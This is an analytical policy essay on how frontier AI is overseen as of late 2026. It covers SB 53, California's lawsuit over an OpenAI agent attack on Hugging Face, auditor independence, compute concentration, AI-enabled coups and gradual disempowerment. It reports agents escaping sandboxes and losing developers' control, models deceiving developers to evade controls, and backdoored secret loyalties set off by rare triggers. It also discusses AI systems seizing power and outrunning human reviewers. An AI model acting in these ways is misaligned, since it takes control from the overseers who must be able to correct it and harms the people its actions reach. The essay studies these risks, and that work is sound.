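SB 53 became law in autumn 2025. In their Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat it mainly as a way to collect evidence for later policy. By that standard it has had some success, since New York and Illinois copied much of its design. The report calls the law a "critical first step" but recommends that California develop more capacity for independent testing, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

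The worry about incidents is justified because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer's lawyers could dispute whether the July attack qualified.

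There is little public evidence of enforcement. Not For Private Gain mentions claims that OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but it is unconfirmed whether the state has fined any developer under SB 53.

### California takes OpenAI to court

When California did act against OpenAI, it used much older law. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. He sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance provisions, which protect rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the defendants include the nonprofit whose board committee is supposed to oversee the company's safety.

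These laws allow remedies beyond the fines in SB 53. Bonta is seeking court orders that would change how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The two defendants would owe a total of $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users.

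The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta's office had served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. The two counts may partly reflect different definitions of an incident. Still, METR's team could not have made this comparison, because it had agreed not to examine whether the July attack belonged to a broader pattern. Investigators with legal powers could demand the information.

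OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company's promise to keep working with the attorney general. Bonta still has to prove his case, and the lawsuit came too late to prevent the attack.

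### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Illinois will let each developer hire its own auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat used a similar arrangement to audit factory pollution, and an experiment there provides the best available evidence on what can go wrong. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

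Gujarat required many factories to commission an environmental audit every year. The factories chose the auditors and paid them. For two years, the economists moved a randomly selected half of 473 factories to a different system:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
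4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. The false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, so carelessness cannot explain them.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. The factories also reduced their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones. Because the experiment introduced its changes together, we cannot determine from it how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat checks.

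Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. That should rule out an auditor who owns shares in the company, but it does much less to address the conflict of interest when an auditor wants the same contract next year, which was the problem in Gujarat.

### Could AI audits work the same way?

New York and Illinois can already charge large developers a share of the cost of running their AI laws. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes New York's system. Illinois could collect auditors' fees the same way and draw each auditor by lot from an approved list, which would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor.

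Finding enough auditors for the list would be harder. Illinois wants auditors who follow accepted auditing standards and also understand the safety of frontier models. Accounting firms have experience with auditing standards, and groups like METR have experience with frontier model safety. People who know both subjects often move between the organisations involved. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI. An auditor may therefore be examining a future employer. OpenAI's rules for its November pilots include cooling-off periods, and a state could require them for every auditor.

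Repeat checks would suit some parts of an AI audit better than others. Unlike engineers measuring the same chimney, two experts may honestly disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour is dangerous. They are much less likely to disagree about whether monitoring software covered a particular training run, or whether the company reported an incident within 72 hours. The repairs OpenAI announced after the October review would be a good place to start, because nobody outside the company is known to have tested them.

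Auditors also need to see enough evidence. The Illinois law sets rules on their access, but an auditor who sees only final documents could miss what METR's team found in raw transcripts. The law should at least let auditors choose their own samples. OpenAI's first selection for METR's team contained less than a quarter of the transcripts it eventually provided.

The Illinois auditor can only report and recommend, so an unfavorable audit would not stop a release. Only the attorney general can sue over what the report reveals. In Gujarat, by contrast, the pollution regulator could close a factory, so the worst polluters had good reason to fear an honest pollution reading. An annual audit may also describe a model that the developer has already replaced. Illinois could make audits more useful by requiring developers to send the full report promptly to a board committee that can halt releases,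 as Transluce will do at OpenAI.

### Developers' objections

Developers reasonably worry that outsiders will leak their secrets or give hackers another way in. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems for weaknesses in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A group that held unreleased models or raw reasoning from several developers would be an even more attractive target.

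OpenAI reduces this risk in its pilots by keeping the work on its own premises and computers, but this also makes it easier for the company to watch what evaluators do. Redactions involve a similar trade-off. OpenAI limited the quotations in METR's report to protect intellectual property, but the same limit could hide an embarrassing passage. A state official who could read the full text could tell whether a passage was withheld to protect intellectual property or to avoid embarrassment, without publishing it.

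METR's team used $400,000 worth of computing in six days, so a thorough annual audit might cost several million dollars. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for the smallest developer that Illinois covers, but only 0.025% for one with $20 billion in revenue. Audits also take safety staff's time, which may be scarcer than money. METR's team spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers who were still investigating the attack themselves.

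Levi and colleagues warn of a growing patchwork of state laws, although the three states share most of their thresholds and definitions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also avoids an unnecessary burden by not counting it as deployment when a developer gives a model to an outside group mainly for evaluation. Developers can therefore have models tested early without triggering the duties that come with a release. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws of this kind, and Congress could still override the Illinois law before the first audit.

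## Who controls frontier AI development

Auditors and review panels examine models that someone else has decided to build. Building one takes chips, money and people who know how to train it. A few companies own most of the chips, and two of the leading developers each have a shareholder who can outvote all the others combined.

### Chips, money and leading models

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI calculated these shares from its incomplete records of chip ownership, counting each AI chip as the number of Nvidia H100s, a common type, that would match its peak speed.

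The owners of AI chips do not use all of them themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (90% range) | Main owners of the chips | Who chooses most of the directors |
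|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | OpenAI's nonprofit |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google | Shareholders of Google's parent, Alphabet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX | Elon Musk |

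The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at about 16 million if new chips take three months to install, so the five developers used roughly 38% of it. If installation takes six months, the total falls to 12 million and their share rises to 51%.

That share is probably growing. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% between them and both kept growing at OpenAI's pace while the world's total kept tripling each year, they would have more than 80% within five years. This is only an illustration, because chip factories may not be able to supply them that fast.

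Market value is a poor measure of capital because a company cannot spend it. Anthropic's value briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Anthropic (2026) announced that it sold about 956 million shares at $83 each, which comes to $79.4 billion before fees. That is only slightly more than the $70.7 billion in commitments it must pay by the end of September 2027. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). A new competitor would need backers willing to risk similar sums before it had anything to sell.

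Frontier models are usually compared by their combined score on a set of benchmarks. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Such rankings leave out unreleased models, so they cannot show which developer has the strongest model.

### Founders, investors and suppliers

Mark Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes at Meta but owns only about 13% of the company, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. His special shares carry ten votes each. In May 2026 a shareholder proposal on this unequal structure failed with 26.5% of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes must have supported it.

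Elon Musk has even more control over SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company, xAI. He held 85% of the votes shortly before the company listed its shares in June, according to Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026), and he can elect the entire board under the terms in SpaceX's *S-1/A*. Only holders of his class of shares can remove him as chief executive. Investors will also struggle to sue, because the company's rules send many disputes to private arbitration and forbid class actions, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) explains.

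A founder with this much power can delay a dangerous model without fear of impatient investors. That is the best safety argument for founder control, but the same founder can also rush the model out, and no director can stop him.

Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic's seven founders share control and keep their majority of the general vote even if they give away nearly all their shares. If most of them cannot agree, the vote of their special share is divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, so those shareholders have a real say only when the founders are divided.

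A stock market listing therefore raises money and forces a company to disclose more, but it need not give the new shareholders any control. OpenAI may face a harder choice. It filed confidentially for a listing in June but said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The nonprofit now appoints the company's directors through a special class of shares, and Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit will keep this power after the listing.

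Suppliers can have influence without votes, as Microsoft did during OpenAI's crisis in 2023. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has rights to its key technology until 2032, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI秘密递交IPO申请，倾向2027年上市，目标估值1万亿美元* (2026). But OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon, so Microsoft would now find it harder to pressure the company by threatening to withhold computing power.

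In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of one data centre and part of another from a competitor, xAI, for up to $15 billion a year. The first is equivalent to 300,000 H100s, about a quarter of the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Musk could in principle cut off this supply, but losing the rent would be expensive for SpaceX, whose entire revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion.

### Models that stay inside the company

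Internal deployment gives these owners and managers access to AI that nobody else has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers. Half of OpenAI's total at the end of the year was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, more than SpaceXAI used for all purposes. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

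A stronger private model is valuable because the developer can use it to build the next one. It also makes the public gap between companies misleading. If a rival's best model is three months behind the leader's best public model, but the leader has already been using that model's successor internally for three months, the rival is six months behind.

Models can also pose risks before release. An unreleased model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Yet most outside review begins at release, including under Chinese and European rules.

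Developers have a reasonable objection to closing this gap completely. They produce many experimental versions, and they find out whether a model is dangerous by testing it inside the company. A reviewer who had to approve every experiment would soon approve them without reading much. A more sensible rule would require outside review when a developer first gives a model broad access to the company's source code or lets it carry out AI research. OpenAI already holds an internal review before its employees can use a new model, and it could naturally involve outsiders at that point.

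### What governments can withhold

The US government can deny customers to a developer, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026, and deny chips to foreign developers. Its export controls have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. These controls depend on help from allies, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

State and local authorities also have some influence over frontier AI development, because they can delay the power lines and buildings that developers need to expand. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, and the company's internal forecast for 2027 is at least ten gigawatts. Delays in construction can slow a developer's growth, but they are a poor way to stop a particular model, since the developer can train it on computers it already has.

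Governments are also large customers. After Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that in August a federal court in California ruled that the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation.

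The US government may also become a part-owner of leading AI companies. In June, President Trump said it might take stakes in them (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic was staying out of the plan. In July, Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that each leading company give 5% of its equity to US public funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, 2026). OpenAI's contribution would be worth $42.6 billion at its June valuation of $852 billion.

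If the government held 5% of OpenAI, officials who can delay a model would work for a part-owner that profits from its launch. They might be too lenient with companies in the scheme or too harsh with one that had declined to join. This conflict of interest is a bigger problem than control of the board, since a 5% stake would not let the government choose OpenAI's directors. A month before his proposal was reported, Altman had argued that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Spreading ownership to the public fits that view, but giving the shares to a government that also reviews models would concentrate power in another way.

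### The advantage of having read the rules

The federal review framework is unpublished, so developers who know its rules have an advantage even if officials apply it fairly. They can schedule tests, prepare the right documents and promise customers a realistic launch date, while other developers may spend money on unnecessary safeguards or discover a problem just before launch. Investors may also prefer a company that can tell them how long a review will take.

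A coalition of more than 25 organisations called for the document's publication in September, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, Stan reported. Officials had shown the document to selected companies but largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

This complaint is weaker for developers that publish their models' weights, because the framework exempts open models. The company with the most to lose is a newcomer that sells access to a closed model and is about to cross the secret threshold for the first time. The harm is plausible, but no such company is publicly known to have lost a launch or an investor this way.

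### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI more capable than people could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. They think this could happen in an established democracy. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A coup normally needs many helpers. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse or warn others.
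2. Sufficiently capable AI could do those people's jobs. A president or general could replace them with systems that obey only one leader.
3. The people who build AI could give it a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and turn against the government after the army had deployed them.
4. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion.
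5. With one or more of these advantages, the group could increase its power until nobody was able to stop it.

The argument assumes that AI can replace soldiers and officials, and that governments will let it. Armies usually adopt new equipment slowly, and a government could keep people in charge of weapons. But hacking and persuasion do not require robots, so exclusive access to the best AI systems could become dangerous long before armies are automated.

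The plotters would also need a large lead. If other groups had systems almost as good, they could use them to detect the plot and defend themselves. Today's leads of a few months may be too small for a takeover, but if AI began to automate AI research, the leader could make far more progress in that time.

Finally, the AI has to do what the plotters want. In a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it. An attempted coup could therefore make it easier for AI systems with their own goals to take power instead.

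In their essay, Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers forbid their systems from assisting a coup, audit them for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments oversee developers more closely, set rules for their own use of advanced AI and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. They argue that even powerful leaders have good reason to agree to this now, while none of them knows who would otherwise get the chance to seize power.

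Buying from several suppliers would make it harder for one developer to plant a secret loyalty throughout a government's AI systems, but easier for a leader to replace a supplier that refused an improper request. The government's punishment of Anthropic shows that suppliers can suffer for such refusals. A rule forbidding certain uses would protect the public better if it applied to every supplier.

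Auditing a model for secret loyalties would require much more access than outside evaluators usually get. A secret loyalty might appear only in response to a rare trigger, so an auditor reading transcripts of ordinary use could easily miss it. The auditor would have to examine how the developer trained the model and who could change the training data.

### Does competition keep control dispersed?

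Competition is the strongest evidence against the idea that a small group already controls the frontier, but it spreads control among only a few companies. Five well-funded developers can each decide what to train, and no single chief executive can decide what all of them build. The lead has changed hands among companies that already had enormous amounts of money and computing power. By June 2026, OpenAI appeared to be losing its early advantage to Google and Anthropic, according to an analyst quoted by O'Brien. Competition also makes restraint harder, because a developer that stops may lose its place to another.

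Downloadable models give far more people access to AI. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, a model six months behind could complete only tasks less than half as long as those the leading model could complete.

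Anyone with suitable computers can run and modify a downloaded model, and neither Moonshot nor a government can withdraw it. This makes it much harder for a company to charge monopoly prices or for a government to cut off users. Downloading a model does not give users any control over what Moonshot trains next or whether it publishes the new weights. Users need chips to run the model, and five American companies own most of them.

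Chinese developers disperse control over frontier AI in one important respect, because the US government cannot order them to stop. This gives more power to the developers and to the Chinese government, which can still pressure them to stop publishing. Users elsewhere get more models to choose from but no say in how developers build future ones.

Courts and American states can limit what developers and the federal government do. The ruling on Anthropic protected a company's right to refuse, which left one decision with the company instead of the Pentagon. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could go further if a judge orders changes to how the company tests its agents. State reporting and audit laws make it easier to find out what developers are doing, but companies still choose what to build.

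Employees have more direct power over the frontier because developers cannot yet train new models without them. OpenAI's staff showed this in 2023, when their threat to leave helped restore Altman as chief executive. As that example suggests, a staff revolt will not necessarily make a company more cautious. A stock market listing may make it easier for employees to leave, since they can eventually sell their shares without waiting for the company to arrange a sale. But if AI takes over most of the research, a company could lose many of its researchers and still build the next model.

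## What the cases share, and how decisions move away from formal bodies

Employees, founders and suppliers can shape frontier AI without sitting on any oversight body, but the table compares only the bodies. "Unknown" means that no public record settles the point.

| Body | What it may decide | What it gets to know | Who appoints or pays it | Staff and time | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
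| OpenAI's nonprofit board, to 2023 | Who runs the company | What managers told it | Its own members | Six directors, three from the company | Removed the chief executive for five days |
| Deployment Safety Board | Approval before release | Test files, though GPT-4 reached India first | OpenAI and Microsoft | Unknown | Possibly held up two GPT-4 enhancements |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safeguards and halts for public releases | Company briefings; unknown when it heard of the sandbox escapes | OpenAI's nonprofit | Part-time members, no known staff | Two delays, for unknown reasons |
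| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of seven directors | What it asks for, with exceptions | Trustees choose their successors | Four trustees with other jobs | Changed the board; effect on models unknown |
| OpenAI's well-being council | Nothing | Adult mode plans, after Altman's announcement | OpenAI | Eight outside experts | Unknown |
| US Commerce Department and White House | Export licences, plus informal requests | Voluntary previews of up to 30 days | The president | Government testers, number unknown | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn, GPT-5.6 delayed |
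| Britain's AI Security Institute | Nothing | Unreleased models, by agreement | British government | Over 100 specialists | Better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| EU scientific panel and AI Office | Panel: alerts. Commission: recalls and fines | What the Commission demands | European Commission | Up to 60 part-time experts; over 125 office staff | Unknown |
| China's internet regulator | Whether a public service may launch | Company filings and official tests | Chinese government | Unknown | Removed products; effect on leading models unknown |
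| METR and other invited evaluators | Nothing | What the developer agrees to share | The developer invites them | Small teams, for days to months | Probably some repairs to OpenAI's monitoring |

No body in the table is known to combine the power to stop a model, a large technical staff of its own and a public record of its decisions. The British institute and METR have learned a great deal about unreleased systems but cannot stop any of them, as one would expect from Aghion and Tirole's model. Publicity may also partly explain the pattern, since companies like to announce cooperation and rarely describe a refusal.

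### Five ways a decision leaves a body

An oversight body can keep all its formal powers and still lose a decision, for example when someone else decides before the body's turn comes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his warning that the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outside testers examine models that already exist, so they had no say in whether Anthropic should train this one. Amodei's decision was cautious, but a chief executive who rushed into training would avoid review in the same way. By the time testers examined the model, the company would have spent a great deal of money on it and might already be using it.

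Other decisions concern subjects that the body doesn't cover. China's regulator reviews what a chatbot tells the Chinese public, while developers have largely decided for themselves whether to publish a model's weights. For people outside China, the weights matter far more than the chatbot's answers about Party history. The regulator's rules date from 2023 and address the worries officials had about chatbots then, so this gap is not the result of a dispute the regulator lost.

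A decision can move from one office to another that can act faster. The June 2026 executive order planned classified tests and previews lasting up to 30 days, but a letter from the Commerce Department got Fable 5 and Mythos 5 taken offline the same night. *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, called this the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models. A letter to one company can also affect the rest of the industry. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

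Private negotiation leaves even less of a record. When the White House asked OpenAI to narrow the release of GPT-5.6, it apparently issued no order that a court could overturn. OpenAI's safety committee may have reviewed the launch, but the date of the broad release depended on talks between the company and the government.

Finally, people whom a company cannot replace can overturn a decision by threatening to leave. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but they reinstated him when nearly all the employees threatened to resign.

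These problems need different remedies. A legislature could extend a reviewer's remit to training runs and published weights, make emergency letters expire unless another office confirms them, and require officials to disclose their requests to developers. But no charter can stop staff from resigning, so a board can only prepare by finding out beforehand what they would do.

### Why a body can outlast its influence

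A company may have good reasons to keep a body that no longer decides anything. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic sociological explanation. Most people share ideas about what a responsible organisation looks like, such as a hospital with licensed doctors or a large company with a safety department. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, which helps it attract money and protects it from accusations of negligence, even if the structures do nothing for its work.

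Formal structures sometimes get in the way of the work. Managers could then abandon them, admit that they are for show or promise to reform them later, but each choice would reduce the organization's legitimacy. Meyer and Rowan argue that managers can avoid this conflict by decoupling the structure from the work. They keep the official structure, let staff work informally and avoid inspections that would expose the gap. Goals become too vague for anyone to fail: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients. Schools produce students, not learning." Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith, so the people in a decoupled body can all be sincere.

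If Meyer and Rowan are right, decoupling should be most common where outsiders struggle to judge the product. Parents, for example, cannot easily measure what a school has taught. Organisations in the same industry should also look alike on paper but differ in practice.

OpenAI's safety committee fits this account in some ways. It helped the company win approval for its restructuring, and both its proceedings and the contract behind its powers are secret. September's Joint Commitment called for independent board committees, which could spread the committee's structure faster than its powers. OpenAI's description of safety cases as an "aspirational north star" also resembles the promise of later reform. The two delays Kolter described fit less well, especially if they were costly, but nobody outside the company knows whether they were.

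Britain's institute is harder to explain as ceremony, because it gives developers a list of weaknesses that their engineers can reproduce, and the engineers have changed products in response. China's numerical pass marks also make it harder for companies to decouple formal compliance from practice, at least over what a chatbot says. Both cases are compatible with Meyer and Rowan's theory, which allows that people can make standards of judgement clearer or vaguer over time.

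Courts can reward empty structures too. In her 2016 book *Working Law*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws. The laws banned discrimination but left much unclear about what employers had to do. Employers adopted policies and complaint procedures, which their lawyers and personnel managers presented as compliance. Judges came to accept the procedures as evidence that employers had obeyed the law. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on the book, describes the resulting workplace rules as looking like a ban on discrimination but hardly affecting how much of it occurs.

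Edelman's account applies best where the law is ambiguous, nobody has a clear measure of success, and lawyers or other intermediaries interpret the rules. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. Developers write their own safety frameworks, experts disagree about how to measure catastrophic risk, and private auditors will judge compliance in Illinois. On this theory, the auditors will drift towards checking that the right documents exist, and courts will come to accept a clean audit as proof that the developer took care.

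California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an early test of Edelman's theory. OpenAI can cite a committee, a framework and detailed incident reports. If the judge accepted these as proof of reasonable care without asking what the committee did before the Hugging Face attack, the case would strongly support the theory. So far it counts against the theory, because Rob Bonta, the attorney general who negotiated the committee's role in 2025, sued OpenAI anyway.

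Symbolic compliance can still do some good. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) points out that turning a legal duty into management routines is not always harmful. A company might create a committee mostly for appearances and then appoint someone who takes the job seriously. A company's promises also give critics something to check, as when the coalition Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on 20 concessions the company had made.

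The Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot argued in *The English Constitution* that ceremony was essential to government. He distinguished the "dignified" parts of the British constitution, headed by the Queen, from the "efficient" parts, headed by the prime minister. The dignified parts win people's loyalty, and the efficient parts use it to govern. Bagehot thought the system depended on the cabinet, a committee that joined the legislature to the executive, rather than on the strict separation of powers or the balance between monarch, Lords and Commons that other writers of his time described.

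Bagehot's distinction suggests looking for the real decision-makers in a small, fairly new group that gets little attention in the official account. It also implies that this group would be weaker without the dignified body, whereas a decoupled structure in Meyer and Rowan's sense may contribute nothing to the decisions. OpenAI fits this description fairly well. The nonprofit represents the mission, which helps the company attract staff and reassure regulators, while the company runs the models.

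But Bagehot thought people revered old institutions most, and AI oversight bodies are only a few years old. Google's council lasted nine days. Developers have instead relied on the prestige of their appointees, who include a retired general and a former chair of the Federal Reserve. This prestige may impress regulators more than staff. In the November 2023 crisis, OpenAI's board was neither dignified nor efficient in Bagehot's sense, because it could not win its employees' loyalty or make its own decision last.

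### Gradual disempowerment

In all five ways of losing a decision, people inside companies or governments gained it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry that AI systems will increasingly make such decisions instead. They argue that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and government even if AI improves only step by step. Unlike an AI-enabled coup, this would not require anyone to plan it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

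1. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more.
2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people. Companies and governments that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't, so competition spreads the change.
3. An institution that needs people less has less reason to serve them. Governments that live on oil revenue, for example, depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them.
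4. Losses in one area make other areas harder to defend. Companies that grow rich from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
5. Elections and official posts survive, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws, explain them and carry them out.

Kulveit and colleagues write that oversight boards could remain in place but "struggle to exercise real control" over the AI systems that implement policy. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, made a similar point in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He told senators that people at a developer with fully automated research would be like the directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on AI-generated explanations to know what was happening. He guessed there was about a 50% chance of such automation by the end of 2028. His group sharply shortened its forecasts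 in November.

The agents behind the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read them. Kokotajlo expects automated research to involve groups of agents hundreds of times larger. A group that produced 200 times as much material would create about 117 working years of reading. A committee would have to rely on a summary, probably written by an AI system. METR's investigators already relied on AI agents to get through the transcripts of the attack.

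The main objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In their account, feedback between institutions makes each loss worse, but Jedlička thinks they neglect feedback that would slow the process. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause the withdrawals that ruin it, and fear of advanced AI could likewise change politics before the technology arrives. He calls such a sudden social break a "social singularity".

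Events in 2026 give Jedlička some support. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, but a bill in Congress, a lawsuit from California and a pause in OpenAI's training followed within four months. Gradual disempowerment becomes much less likely if people react this strongly to early warnings.

Kulveit and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They argue that people might fail to notice the danger or to work together to stop it, because economic pressure also changes politics and culture. Their theory also suggests that strikes and mass resignations work because somebody needs the people who take part, so resistance today is weak evidence about resistance after AI has replaced them. Jedlička could answer that people who foresee this will act sooner. The disagreement is then largely about whether enough people will become alarmed while they still have bargaining power.

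Jedlička's alternative may not be safer. He expects AI's development to branch, reverse or jump as groups fight over it, and that conflict could do great damage. We also can't predict from early resistance whether the resulting rules will work. A government could respond to public alarm by creating another board that relies on AI summaries.

For now, gradual disempowerment is a forecast about oversight bodies and does not explain their record. An early sign would be that reviewers can no longer find problems that their AI summary omits. A developer could test for this by having an outside expert pick a known flaw from the raw records and omit it from the summary. If the committee never found the flaw, its oversight would effectively be limited to what the summary reports.

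### Quiet influence, youth and powers held in reserve

An oversight body may be useful even if it has never visibly changed a decision. It may do most of its work before anyone makes a formal decision, as the US surveillance court does when it comments on draft applications. The body had real influence if drafts show that launch plans changed in substance after the reviewer's comments, or if engineers wrote that they had dropped an idea because the reviewer would object, but probably not if only the wording changed.

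Britain's brief loss of access in September 2026 allows another comparison, because Mythos 5.1 reached its first customers without a British test. If the British institute later found worse flaws in that model's safeguards than in those of models it had tested before launch, its pre-launch testing had probably mattered. Equally good safeguards would be harder to interpret, because the institute might never have added much, or Anthropic might have learned enough from earlier tests to manage without it.

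Some bodies may be too young to judge. Bagehot made this point about Britain's Reform Act of 1867, which gave many more men the vote. He wrote that the new voters "do not yet know their own power". The real effects of the previous Reform Act, of 1832, took many years to appear, and he thought anyone who tried to judge them in 1836 would have been wrong.

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest case for being given more time, because its power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to start only in August 2026. Anthropic's Trust also developed slowly. It took about 17 months to fill a majority of board seats after it gained the right to do so. A body that is growing into its powers should hire staff, ask for more information and eventually win an open disagreement, unlike one with no real power, whose staff and blank record would stay the same year after year.

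But age does not guarantee influence. The US drug regulator consulted its expert committees less over time, even though it usually followed their votes. In Europe, a sensible deadline for accepting inexperience as an explanation is August 2027, when providers of older models must also comply. If by then the panel had sent no alert, the AI Office had made no formal demand, and neither could name a change that a provider had made after informal talks, that explanation would be hard to defend.

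Other powers matter only in emergencies, so outsiders can easily mistake them for defunct ones. The Commerce Department had apparently never used its interim export controls before it applied them to Fable 5. Those controls would have been poorly suited to stopping the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the main model involved was internal and had no foreign customers. After that attack, members of the House of Representatives proposed a more direct emergency power, a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

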